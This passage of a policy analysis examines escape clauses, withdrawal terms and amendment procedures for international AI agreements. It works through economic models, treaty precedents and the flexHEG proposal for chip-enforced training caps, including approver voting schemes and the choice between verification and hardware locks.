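Even a well-chosen cost can fail if people expect the wrong thing. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studies a government that has promised a fixed exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost c. It devalues if

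λα(φ + g + u)² > c.

Here u is a shock that reduces employment, g is the amount by which employment normally falls short of the government's target, and φ is the devaluation that workers expected when they negotiated their wages. The weight α measures how much the government cares about employment, and λ is the share of the loss that devaluing removes. Workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages, which reduces employment if the government then keeps its promise.

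Suppose g = 1, α = 1, λ = ½ and c = 2. The shock is 0 in eight years out of ten, 3 in one year and −3 in one year. If workers expect a devaluation only in the bad year, φ is about 0.21. Devaluing in an ordinary year would then save only 0.73, which is less than c, so the government keeps its promise. But if workers expect it to devalue in ordinary years too, φ rises to about 1.09 and devaluing saves 2.19. That is more than c, so the government devalues, even though neither the economy nor the cost of the exit has changed.

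| | Average loss, not counting the government's political cost |
| --- | --- |
| No exit | 2.80 |
| Exit, and workers expect the government to use it only in the bad year | 2.38 |
| Exit, and workers expect the government to use it in ordinary years too | 3.13 |

So the same exit can be better or worse than having no exit. Rival powers could face a similar problem with an AI agreement. If each expects the other to leave over a minor complaint, each will prepare to race, and those preparations will make it harder for the other to stay.

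Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, look at exits that states use temporarily before returning to an agreement. Most trade agreements have such escape clauses, because governments can't predict when an industry will demand protection from imports. Let B be what a government would gain by breaking the rules this year, c the cost of using the escape clause, and K the highest cost it would pay to keep the agreement alive. The government then

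- complies if B is less than c,
- pays c and escapes for a while if B is at least c and c is no more than K,
- abandons the agreement if B and c are both greater than K.

Suppose B is 5 in most years and 60 in one bad year out of ten, and K is 40. If c is 3, the government escapes every year and the agreement achieves little. If c is 50, the government complies in ordinary years but leaves for good in the bad year. With any c between 5 and 40, the government complies in ordinary years and escapes in the bad year without leaving the agreement.

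A government that uses an escape clause penalises itself in public, for example by lowering another trade barrier to compensate its partners, because it wants them to keep cooperating. No court has to enforce the penalty. The institution only has to confirm that the government carried it out, which would suit great powers. A machine could do some of that checking.

But K depends on how much a government values future cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner point out that a government that cares less about the future will tolerate only a smaller penalty for escaping. A power that expects to win an AI race within months may have a K close to zero, and then no penalty will be both large enough to discourage it from escaping and small enough to keep it in the agreement.

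Trade rules also offer exits that differ in how burdensome they are. Governments that use the main escape clause in the world trade rules must compensate the countries they hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. They can avoid this by using antidumping duties, which are meant for goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Governments invoked the antidumping clause more than two thousand times between 1970 and 2001. In the United States, industries brought only 92 cases under the main escape clause between 1975 and 1990, and 13 of those cases led to protection. These figures cover different places and periods, but they fit the theory that people use the least burdensome exit available.

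### When a simple limit is enough

An agreement can also avoid some emergencies by leaving each party free to choose within a limit. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out when this is best. They mainly study people tempted to save too little, but also apply their results to governments that overspend.

A government spends x now and leaves s for later. Citizens want it to maximise θU(x) + W(s), where U and W measure the benefits of spending now and later, and θ, which only the government knows, measures how badly the country needs spending now. The government instead maximises θU(x) + βW(s), where β is less than 1, so it gives too little weight to the future.

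A simple spending cap, with complete freedom below it, is best if and only if

G(θ) = F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ)

never falls as θ rises to θₚ, the level of need at which the cap starts to bind. F(θ) is the probability that the need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is the corresponding probability density. If θₚ lies inside the range of possible needs, it satisfies

average of θ above θₚ = θₚ / β.

This puts the cap at the amount that citizens would choose for the average case above it. If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, G always rises, and the best cap depends on the government's bias as follows:

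| β | The cap binds when the need exceeds | Share of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |

A mildly biased government should have a lot of freedom, while one with a β of 0.5 should have none.

The condition can fail if moderate needs are much rarer than small ones. Forbidding a middle range of spending may then be better. Most governments in that range would have needs near the bottom of it, so they would spend less, and only a few would spend more. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrects two of the original results and shows that the best contract can involve destroying something of value, even when the need is greatest. This waste can help because a party with a weak excuse is less willing to accept it.

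A cap still doesn't help in a rare emergency that requires far more than it allows. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, therefore add an audit. The government chooses freely up to the cap. If it needs much more, it can request an audit, and it gets the appropriate amount if the audit confirms the need. This is the best possible rule when audits are cheap enough. It also restrains governments with smaller needs, since they can't pretend to have larger ones. When audits cost more, auditing only middling requests is sometimes better, but only if whoever sets the rule can commit to decisions it will later want to change.

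Germany's budget rule has an escape clause. Until 2010, it let the government exceed its limit in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean almost anything. The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a plan to pay back the excess. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, find the same structure in world trade rules. Governments can set tariffs as they like below an agreed ceiling, but must prove that circumstances justify going above it.

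In the malware case, an audit could probably confirm the attack, but not so easily the purpose of the training run.

### How much abuse an agreement can survive

Exits don't have to work perfectly to be worth having. Recall the seller who can spend 30 on a machine that raises the gains from trade by 50, with a 5% chance of a bad event in which a rigid contract would cost the buyer L. Suppose the contract now has an escape valve that always prevents this loss. The buyer also abuses it in a share q of ordinary cases, and each time the seller has to accept an even split worth 25 instead of the full 50. The seller still invests if

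0.95 × (50 − 25q) ≥ 30,

which is true for q up to about 0.74. The buyer could abuse the valve in almost three-quarters of ordinary cases and the seller would still buy the machine.

As long as the seller invests, the contract is worth 17.5 to the two sides together, because abuse only moves money from one to the other. Without the valve, it would be worth 17.5 − 0.05 × L. But the seller's tolerance falls quickly if the machine costs more:

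| Cost of the machine | Highest rate of abuse at which the seller invests |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 74% |
| 35 | 53% |
| 40 | 32% |
| 45 | 11% |

The example makes the valve look better than it would be in practice. The seller either buys the machine or doesn't, whereas real investors can invest a little less as abuse increases. The example also assumes that disputes about whether to open the valve cost nothing and that the valve never fails. If L were 1,000 and the valve failed in 35% of emergencies, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.35 × 1,000 = 17.5, which would wipe out the contract's whole value.

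The example also treats q as a fixed number, but the buyer decides how often to abuse the valve. Each abuse brings the buyer 25, so if the valve is free, the buyer will use it every time and the seller won't invest. A fee can prevent this. If L is 350, any fee between 25 and 350 makes the buyer use the valve only in emergencies.

A fee can't deter false emergencies while still allowing for real ones if a party gains more from escaping the agreement than from averting a real emergency. For a power close to a decisive lead in AI, escape could easily be worth more than protecting its hospitals. Any fee high enough to deter it from inventing an emergency would also deter it from using the valve in a real one. The parties would instead have to limit what the valve permits, for instance by allowing one training run of a fixed size rather than suspending the whole cap.

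### Leaving a decision for later

Lawyers already have ways to postpone a decision without giving anyone unlimited discretion. O'Keefe collects several in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, for agreements that people sign before advanced AI arrives and want to keep in force afterwards. He calls the general idea "constrained temporal decision transmission". The parties agree to be bound by a later decision and set limits on what it can be.

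An option is the easiest of these tools to automate. One side makes an offer it can't withdraw, and the other can accept it later. The two powers could each hold an option to carry out one large defensive training run in a shared facility. A machine would only have to check that the holder had signed and paid.

Somebody has to interpret a contractual standard, such as "reasonable care", or a promise to let a third party settle disputes. A renegotiation clause releases the parties from a term in specified circumstances and leaves them to agree on a new one. If only one side wants a new term, they may end up with none.

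The law can also excuse a party when circumstances change dramatically, but this wouldn't help most states that regret a treaty. Finke explains that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave because of a fundamental change only if the parties didn't foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that the most likely case for an AI treaty would be an outside country gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

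An automated agreement could include many kinds of exit:

| Device | Trigger | Who holds the key | Delay | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | An alarm or complaint | Either party | None | A party pauses repeatedly to avoid its obligations |
| Override by several keys | Enough key-holders sign | A panel | Hours or days | Members are unreachable, deceived or deadlocked |
| Delayed execution | The machine announces what it will do | Anyone with a right to object | A fixed wait | The wait gives a cheater time |
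| Expiry | A date | Both parties, if they want to renew | Years | The parties race before the date |
| Scheduled review | A date | Both parties | Years | Deadlock keeps bad terms in force |
| Withdrawal on notice | A declaration by one party | Each party alone | Months | A party leaves once the terms start to hurt |
| Outside arbitrator | A dispute | The arbitrators | Months | A party blocks appointments or ignores the ruling |
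| Voiding by a future AI model | An agreed question and date | The model and its developer | Years | A party influences the model |

The parties have to decide what a pause stops. Pausing a programmed sanction means that the sanction isn't applied for a while. Pausing a cap on training could mean either that every chip stops or that every chip can run anything, and the second would benefit a country with a large training run ready to start.

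Overrides involve a choice between two mistakes. Suppose there are five key-holders, each with a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, independently of the others:

| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt members can use the override alone | Chance that too few members are reachable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
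| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The calculation that makes three of five look like a good compromise assumes that the members act independently. If a government appoints three of them and can give them orders, it effectively holds the three keys needed.

Delaying a sanction adds little risk when the danger grows slowly. Even in Gan's scenario where a cheater could catch up with the leader in 5.74 months, a three-day wait would use up less than 2% of that time, and it would give people a chance to find out that a sensor was broken. The same wait would be much too long for stopping a cyberattack.

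### Leaving a treaty

States have often used their right to leave a treaty and have sometimes disputed whether another state had that right. Scher and colleagues give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer follow the treaty's limits either.

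Many arms treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but the state usually judges this for itself. The United States relied on such a clause when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many other members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

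The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has stricter withdrawal terms. A state must give a year's notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when that year ends, the treaty binds it until the conflict is over. This prevents a government from leaving when it would most want to. The rule may also help explain why no nuclear-armed state has joined, though those states have many other reasons not to.

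Finke recommends that parties to an AI agreement be able to withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He has in mind an outside country that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members could leave the agreement before the outsider caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

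A four-month notice period is fairly short and would fall at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. Builders may also become faster, and an outsider would then finish before the notice period ended.

Automation could make the notice period much more credible, because a hardware lock would keep working for the full four months. The other parties would then know how long they had to respond.

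### When should limits on AI end?

An agreement can let parties leave in an emergency without specifying when it has achieved its purpose. Finke surveys eight international regimes on weapons and the environment and finds that none of their treaties specifies the conditions under which it has succeeded and should end. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early.

He compares several possible conditions for raising or removing a cap on AI training. A good condition should track the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave states enough control over their own affairs, and have worked before. A date is very easy to verify but doesn't indicate the level of risk. Progress in making AI safe is much more relevant but harder to measure.

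One possible test of progress is to pay people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. In an example Finke discusses, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relaxed its limits automatically after the first test would have relaxed them too soon.

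Other conditions invite manipulation. If lifting the limits depends on the absence of AI accidents, someone who wants to keep them can cause an accident. If the limits end only when a particular country joins a global AI project, that country can keep them in force by staying out.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

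This makes good use of what people learn while the limits are in force. But it seems to favour whichever side wants the agreement to end, because only an extension requires consent. That side could reject every proposed condition and wait. If the limits continued by default, the side that wants to keep them would have the same advantage. The parties might reduce both problems by making the default unattractive to everyone, for example by keeping a cap in force but lowering it a little each month until they agree.

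### Voiding a bad deal and limiting its size

Forethought suggests protecting people who sign early deals they don't understand by letting the parties agree that a future AI model will void the deal if it finds that someone seriously misjudged it. The model would have to judge the decision by what people could have known when they signed, since the loser of any wager will wish they hadn't made it.

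Courts already set aside some contracts because of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but rarely because a party used poor judgement. Forethought suggests that wiser advisers could justify broader grounds for doing so. It also describes how two parties might choose an AI arbiter for a wager about a moral question. They would agree on a developer, the wording of the question and a date, and the model would have to pass tests of fairness and rigour.

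Using a future model as the judge prevents anyone from practising on it in advance, as they could with a judge chosen at signing. But somebody has to train that model, and if the developer is American or Chinese, its government might be able to influence the result. The incentive would be enormous for a power that had taken the lead since signing, because it could compete for everything if the deal were declared void. A voided deal should therefore lead to a modest fallback division rather than no deal at all.

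The limit on stakes that Forethought also suggests doesn't require a judge. It might be 10% of each person's eventual claim, and for great powers even a guarantee that small could provide a lot of insurance. In Forethought's example of a race for 10,000 units with even odds, where each side values resources by their logarithm, the gamble is worth as much as 100 certain units. Suppose the two powers divide just 1,000 units equally and leave the other 9,000 to the winner. The winner gets 9,500 and the loser 500, so the gamble is now worth

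√(9,500 × 500) ≈ 2,180

units for certain. An agreement about a tenth of the resources raises the value of each side's position more than twentyfold. It also reduces the temptation to cheat, because a winner who breaks it gains only another 500 units.

The gain again depends on the logarithm. A small guarantee insures the loser but does little to slow the dangerous race, because the two powers would still be competing for the remaining 9,000 units.

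### Can people be trusted with the key?

Most of these devices rely on people to make better decisions than the machine, but people will sometimes be too slow. The thieves who tricked Drift's security council took Drift's money in twelve minutes, while Arbitrum's council needed about two days to freeze the ether from the Kelp theft. One answer is to let the machine take reversible steps at once but make it wait before taking irreversible ones. For instance, it could freeze a deposit within seconds but confiscate it only after 30 days.

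People may also approve whatever a machine proposes, even when nobody is tricking them as the thieves tricked Drift's council. If 990 of a system's 1,000 proposed sanctions are correct, a reviewer who approves them all without reading will be right 99% of the time and may not hear about the ten mistakes for months. The parties could plant proposals they know to be wrong and record how many each reviewer catches. They could also require reviewers to examine the evidence before seeing the machine's recommendation.

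The hardest problem is that somebody may capture or coerce the key-holders. Forethought warns that if an enforcer is powerful enough to be credible, control of it becomes the most valuable prize. Forethought hopes that the parties could jointly design AI enforcers that nobody can tamper with, but a human override would again give attackers a target.

A party can also disable the body that is supposed to decide disputes. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needed three members to hear an appeal. The United States objected to some of its rulings and blocked new appointments until it had too few members to function. According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, some countries then realised they could appeal "into the void" after losing a case, which prevented any final ruling. An AI agreement could guard against this by naming substitutes in advance, or by letting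 members stay on until somebody replaces them.

Independent arbitrators can still make an exit nearly useless. The campaign group Public Citizen counted 48 attempts by governments to justify a measure under the general exceptions in world trade law, of which 46 failed. Some of the governments probably had weak cases, but a state that expected to lose 96% of the time would be foolish to rely on such an exception in an emergency.

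The parties can make key-holders less attractive targets by giving them less power. Suppose a machine holds a deposit of 100. A key that can send the deposit anywhere is worth up to 100 to a thief. A key that can only delay the deposit's confiscation for 30 days is worth about 0.4, if money earns 5% a year. Key-holders could then stop the machine from doing something irreversible, but they couldn't take the deposit. Arbitrum's rescue worked partly like this, since the council froze the stolen ether but left its release to a wider vote.

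Delay is worth much more to a power that is secretly close to winning a race, so each stop should end automatically unless a larger group renews it. A party should also have to pay more for each additional stop it requests.

Even this doesn't solve the malware case. Being able to stop a penalty works well because waiting is usually the safe course. But when the two powers cap training runs, the irreversible act is letting a run go ahead, since nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of a finished model. Key-holders who could only stop things couldn't help the hospitals, because someone would need the authority to approve a run.

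An option to train one defensive model in a shared facility would be a fairly safe way to grant that power. The country under attack would pay a steep fee, its rival couldn't block the training, and both would receive the model. But a model that can find and repair software flaws can usually help exploit them too, so the two countries would have to decide before any attack whether they were willing to let each other have one.

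## Who can amend rules that are locked into AI chips?

If two governments agreed on such an option, they would still have to write it into the rules on their chips and change those rules when they turned out to be wrong. The most detailed plan for doing this is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues set out in three reports in April 2025.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a security processor in each chip's case, called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it, so it can count the operations that go into a model, sign statements about them, and block a computation that breaks a rule. If somebody tries to open the case, a separate mechanism wipes the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the AI chip. The design would be open source so that rival governments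 could check it for hidden controls.

### How far the technology has got

FlexHEG is still a proposal. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed chips that count their own operations, including flexHEG's version, as plausible technology with no working prototype. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post from early 2026, flexHEG projects received about $4 million and demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but none was still active when the post appeared.

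Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They also estimated that, once a manufacturer began work, chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with few guarantees or none.

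The chip controls closest to becoming law do much less. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The US Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to its annual defence bill, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that either inspections or location signals would meet this requirement, and the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism.

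The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them. The bill is a unilateral export control, and China would have no vote on its rules, so the bill offers little guidance on how rivals could amend rules together.

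### How a chip accepts a new rule

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic procedure:

1. A fixed set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign a new version of the rules before any chip will install it.
2. Each version expires after a set time, for example three months.
3. A majority of the approvers can extend the current version.
4. A chip whose version has expired stops working, or works only under a restricted set of baseline rules.

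Versions expire so that owners have to install new ones. Otherwise the owner of a data centre could avoid a lower cap by keeping the old version forever.

A version's lifetime determines how long a stricter rule can take to reach every chip. If the approvers lower the cap just after owners have installed a three-month version, some owners can train under the old cap for almost three months. A looser rule takes effect sooner because owners want it. A one-month lifetime would shorten the delay, but the approvers would face twelve deadlines a year instead of four.

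### Three approvers

Suppose the approvers are two great powers, A and B, and a bloc of smaller states, C. Malware is spreading through A's hospitals, and A wants a higher cap so it can train a defensive model.

If all three agree, they sign a version with the higher cap and A can install it the same day.

The cap stays where it is for as long as B refuses. A and C can extend the old version, so nobody's chips lock, but A still can't train its model. Aarne and Petrie note that when every approver must consent to a new restriction, the most risk-tolerant one decides whether it passes. By the same logic, the most cautious or most hostile approver decides whether to lift a restriction. The first version of the rules therefore matters a great deal, because it stays in force whenever the approvers can't agree on a change.

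If A and C combine against B, they can't impose a new rule, since B would have to sign it, but they can refuse to extend the current version. B alone isn't a majority, so when the version expires, every chip locks, including those of A and C. They could threaten to let this happen unless B shared its best models, for example. Carrying out the threat would hurt A and C too, but they would only have to do nothing until the deadline. The threat would work best if B depended on its chips more than A and C depended on theirs.

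The approvers can reduce this danger by changing the number of signatures that an extension needs, though only by creating another:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can shut down every chip by refusing | Who can keep an old version running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one approver |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Any one | Only all three together |

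If one signature is enough, an approver could agree to a lower cap and then secretly extend the old version for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

With only two approvers, a majority vote isn't a middle option, because a majority of two is both of them. If both must approve, either power can shut down every chip by withholding its approval. If one approval is enough, either power can extend the old rules by itself.

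The power to shut everything down could also be a benefit. If AI development might endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only while every major power consents. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the lock applied only to research chips, and chips that run existing models could fall back on baseline rules.

### What still works after the rules expire

Baseline rules might allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips, plus uses that the authorities have permanently declared safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights.

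A baseline makes hostage-taking less effective. If A and C let the rules expire, B could no longer train large new models, but its hospitals could keep using the models they already had. The baseline wouldn't help A during the malware attack, because the defensive model requires a large new training run.

Petrie and Aarne point out that it is hard to choose how much the baseline should allow. If it allows too much, the approvers can't govern much, and if it allows too little, it is almost the same as having no baseline. Nobody can force owners to update the baseline, so a security flaw in it might be permanent. A model the authorities had declared safe would also remain legal on every chip after somebody discovered how to misuse it.

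### Voting instead of unanimity

The approvers could instead accept any change that receives at least k of n votes. Blocking a change then takes n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs four of five votes, one opponent still leaves four in favour and the change passes, so blocking it takes two opponents.

Suppose A and B have three votes each and three smaller states have one each, for a total of nine. If a change needs seven votes, three votes can block it, so A and B each have a veto, while the smaller states can block it only if all three refuse. If a change needs six votes, blocking it takes four, so neither A nor B has a veto. A and the three smaller states could then approve the defensive training run over B's objection.

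A majority could also approve a run that state A wanted only to get ahead of state B, or pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by B. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to negotiate vetoes for themselves. But without vetoes, the other states can restrain one that is about to dominate them. A government might accept a system without vetoes if it did not know whether it would end up in the majority or alone.

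Petrie and Aarne suggest that different changes could need different majorities. For example, moving the cap between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ operations might take five of the nine votes, while rewriting the whole system might take seven. This would let the approvers respond to many emergencies without giving a small majority control of everything.

An update can also change who approves later updates. Under a four-of-five rule, four states could sign an update that removes the fifth state's key and requires only three of the remaining four to approve later updates. Three of those four could then remove another state in the same way. The voting rule therefore needs at least as much protection as any other rule on the chip.

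### Rules that can only loosen

Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules can become more permissive but never stricter. It is fairly easy to build, because versions don't have to expire. Owners install a new version only if it lets them do more.

Under a ratchet, nobody can hold the chips hostage, since there is no deadline, and nobody can abuse the system by adding burdens later. But the approvers also can't tighten a cap that better algorithms have made too loose, or force owners to repair a security flaw. They could start with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious accident, and loosen them as they learned what was safe.

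A mistaken permission would then be permanent. If the approvers responded to the malware by raising the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations, the cap would stay at that level after the attack ended. They would do better to authorise only the defensive run, which flexHEG chips could in principle allow by accepting a signed approval for that run alone.

### Why rules about future rules are hard to write

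Governments would find it easier to give up their vetoes if the chips could reject abusive rules by themselves. David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG included such limits. For example, no later version could have required the chips to report their owners' activities to an authority.

A chip can easily check that a new cap is no lower than 10²⁵ operations, but it would have much more trouble checking that a rule treats every state fairly. For example, a rule that slows down all chips with a certain kind of memory doesn't mention any country, but it is a sanction in practice if only one country uses those chips.

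To forbid rules like this, the designers would need a formal language for writing rules, and they would have to use it to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" exactly. The language would have to be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what a rule could do. The program that applied these definitions would have to be impossible to update, so the designers would have to get it right the first time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that even if all this were feasible, the states that set the rules might not want to limit which rules they could set later.

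Limits on future rules are therefore an incomplete contract too, and the parties can't amend this one without replacing the chips.

### Should the chips block a breach or only report it?

Aarne and Petrie expect that verification agreements, in which the chips only report what each side is doing, would often be more stable than rulesets, so they don't think locks are always the better choice.

A cap locked into chips restrains the injured side when it needs to respond to a breach. If B breaks a verification agreement and A finds out, A can resume its own training the same day because nothing restricts its chips. Under a ruleset agreement, B might find a way to free its own chips from the cap. Even if A finds out, the cap still applies to A's chips, and lifting it requires B's signature. B can extend its lead while A looks for another way out.

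Verification would also have been more flexible during the malware attack. A could have trained the defensive model at once, and B would have had to decide whether to treat the run as a breach. B might have judged wrongly, but it couldn't have stopped A from protecting its hospitals. Verification gives governments little new power to abuse, because a chip's owner always knows what the chip is reporting and can refuse.

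Both sides in a verification agreement have many unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapses, they can immediately use all of them for the forbidden kinds of training.

Owners could also bind their own chips for a fixed time, without giving anyone else control over them. For example, two powers could each commit their chips to a cap for a year and renew every six months. If one fails to renew, the other has six months' warning. But a power that regrets its commitment has to wait between six and twelve months for it to end, which is much too long in an emergency. Shorter commitments would reduce both the wait and the warning. The powers could build trust by taking turns, each committing a fraction of its chips at a time.

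Neither kind of agreement has to rely on chips alone. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include verification built into the chips.

### When does breaking the agreement pay?

Aarne and Petrie support their argument with a simple model of two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. If one breaks it, both start to race, and the race ends in a catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise, one side wins. Winning is worth W, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The side that broke the agreement wins with probability q, as long as there is no catastrophe. Breaking it is therefore worth

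W × (1 − p) × q.

The agreement is stable if this is less than 1, or in other words if

q < 1 / (W × (1 − p)).

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the limit on q is 1/1.35, or about 74%. The main text of the report rounds this to 75%, but at that level cheating is slightly better than keeping the agreement, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125. The main text also gives 1.5 as the minimum relative value of winning, but the calculation requires it to be the maximum.

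Another threshold needs a larger correction. Aarne and Petrie write that the agreement is stable for any value of q if p is greater than 1/W. Since q can't exceed 1, the correct condition is that p is greater than 1 − 1/W. If W is 1.5, the risk must be above 33%, not 67%. Their version also implausibly implies that a bigger prize makes people easier to deter from racing for it.

The corrected limits are these:

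| Value of winning (W) | Limit on q if p is 10% | Limit on q if p is 20% | Limit on q if p is 40% | Stable for any q if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 93% | none | none | 17% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | none | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 56% | 67% |

Two evenly matched powers would each have a q of 50% if moving first brought no advantage. If the limit is below 50%, they would rather race than keep the agreement, no matter how quickly they could detect cheating.

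The conclusion therefore depends mainly on W. Aarne and Petrie say W would be between 2 and 10 if states valued resources in proportion to their quantity, and close to 1 if they cared mostly about keeping what they have. In Forethought's example of a race for 10,000 units, which uses a logarithmic scale, W is only about 1.08. With no risk of catastrophe, the limit on q is then about 92%, the same point at which Forethought's leader stops accepting an even split.

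The model probably makes agreements look a little too stable, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than die in a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit of 74% would fall to 68%.

It also shows when a leading power would sign. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would accept if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%, or if its rival offered concessions worth more than 0.08. The rival can expect only 0.27 from a race, so it could make large concessions and still do better than by racing.

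Suppose that quick detection keeps q at 55% under a verification agreement. A power that escapes a lock has an 80% chance of winning, because its rival's chips are still bound. With W at 1.5 and p at 10%, breaking the verification agreement is worth 0.74 and escaping the lock is worth 1.08, so only escaping the lock would tempt a government.

But the model leaves out how hard it is to escape a lock. Governments sometimes cheat when it isn't in their interest, and a lock could prevent many of those breaches. With the same numbers, the victim of a breach is left with 0.61 under verification and 0.27 under a lock, compared with 1 if both had kept the agreement. For the victim to be equally well off on average, breaches would have to be about 54% as likely under a lock as under verification. A well-designed lock might reduce breaches much further, though nobody can estimate the reduction for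 hardware that doesn't exist yet.

In the model, governments also have more reason to keep a verification agreement if its collapse would be more dangerous. Raising p from 10% to 25% raises the limit on q from 74% to 89%. But this stronger incentive would not reduce the danger if the agreement collapsed anyway.

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a breach that could be decisive almost immediately. If B could gain an unbeatable lead within hours, being free to respond the next day would help A very little. With q at 95%, cheating on a verification agreement would be worth 1.28, and a lock that prevented the breach would be more stable. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie didn't find such a rapid lead particularly plausible as long as the chips reported almost in real time. But its plausibility depends on what AI systems can do in a few hours, which is changing quickly.

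They also suggest combining the two approaches. The chips would block especially dangerous kinds of training, and governments would share verified results of safety tests on other powerful models. This would make the most sense if the powers used locks only against breaches that would leave the other side no time to respond.
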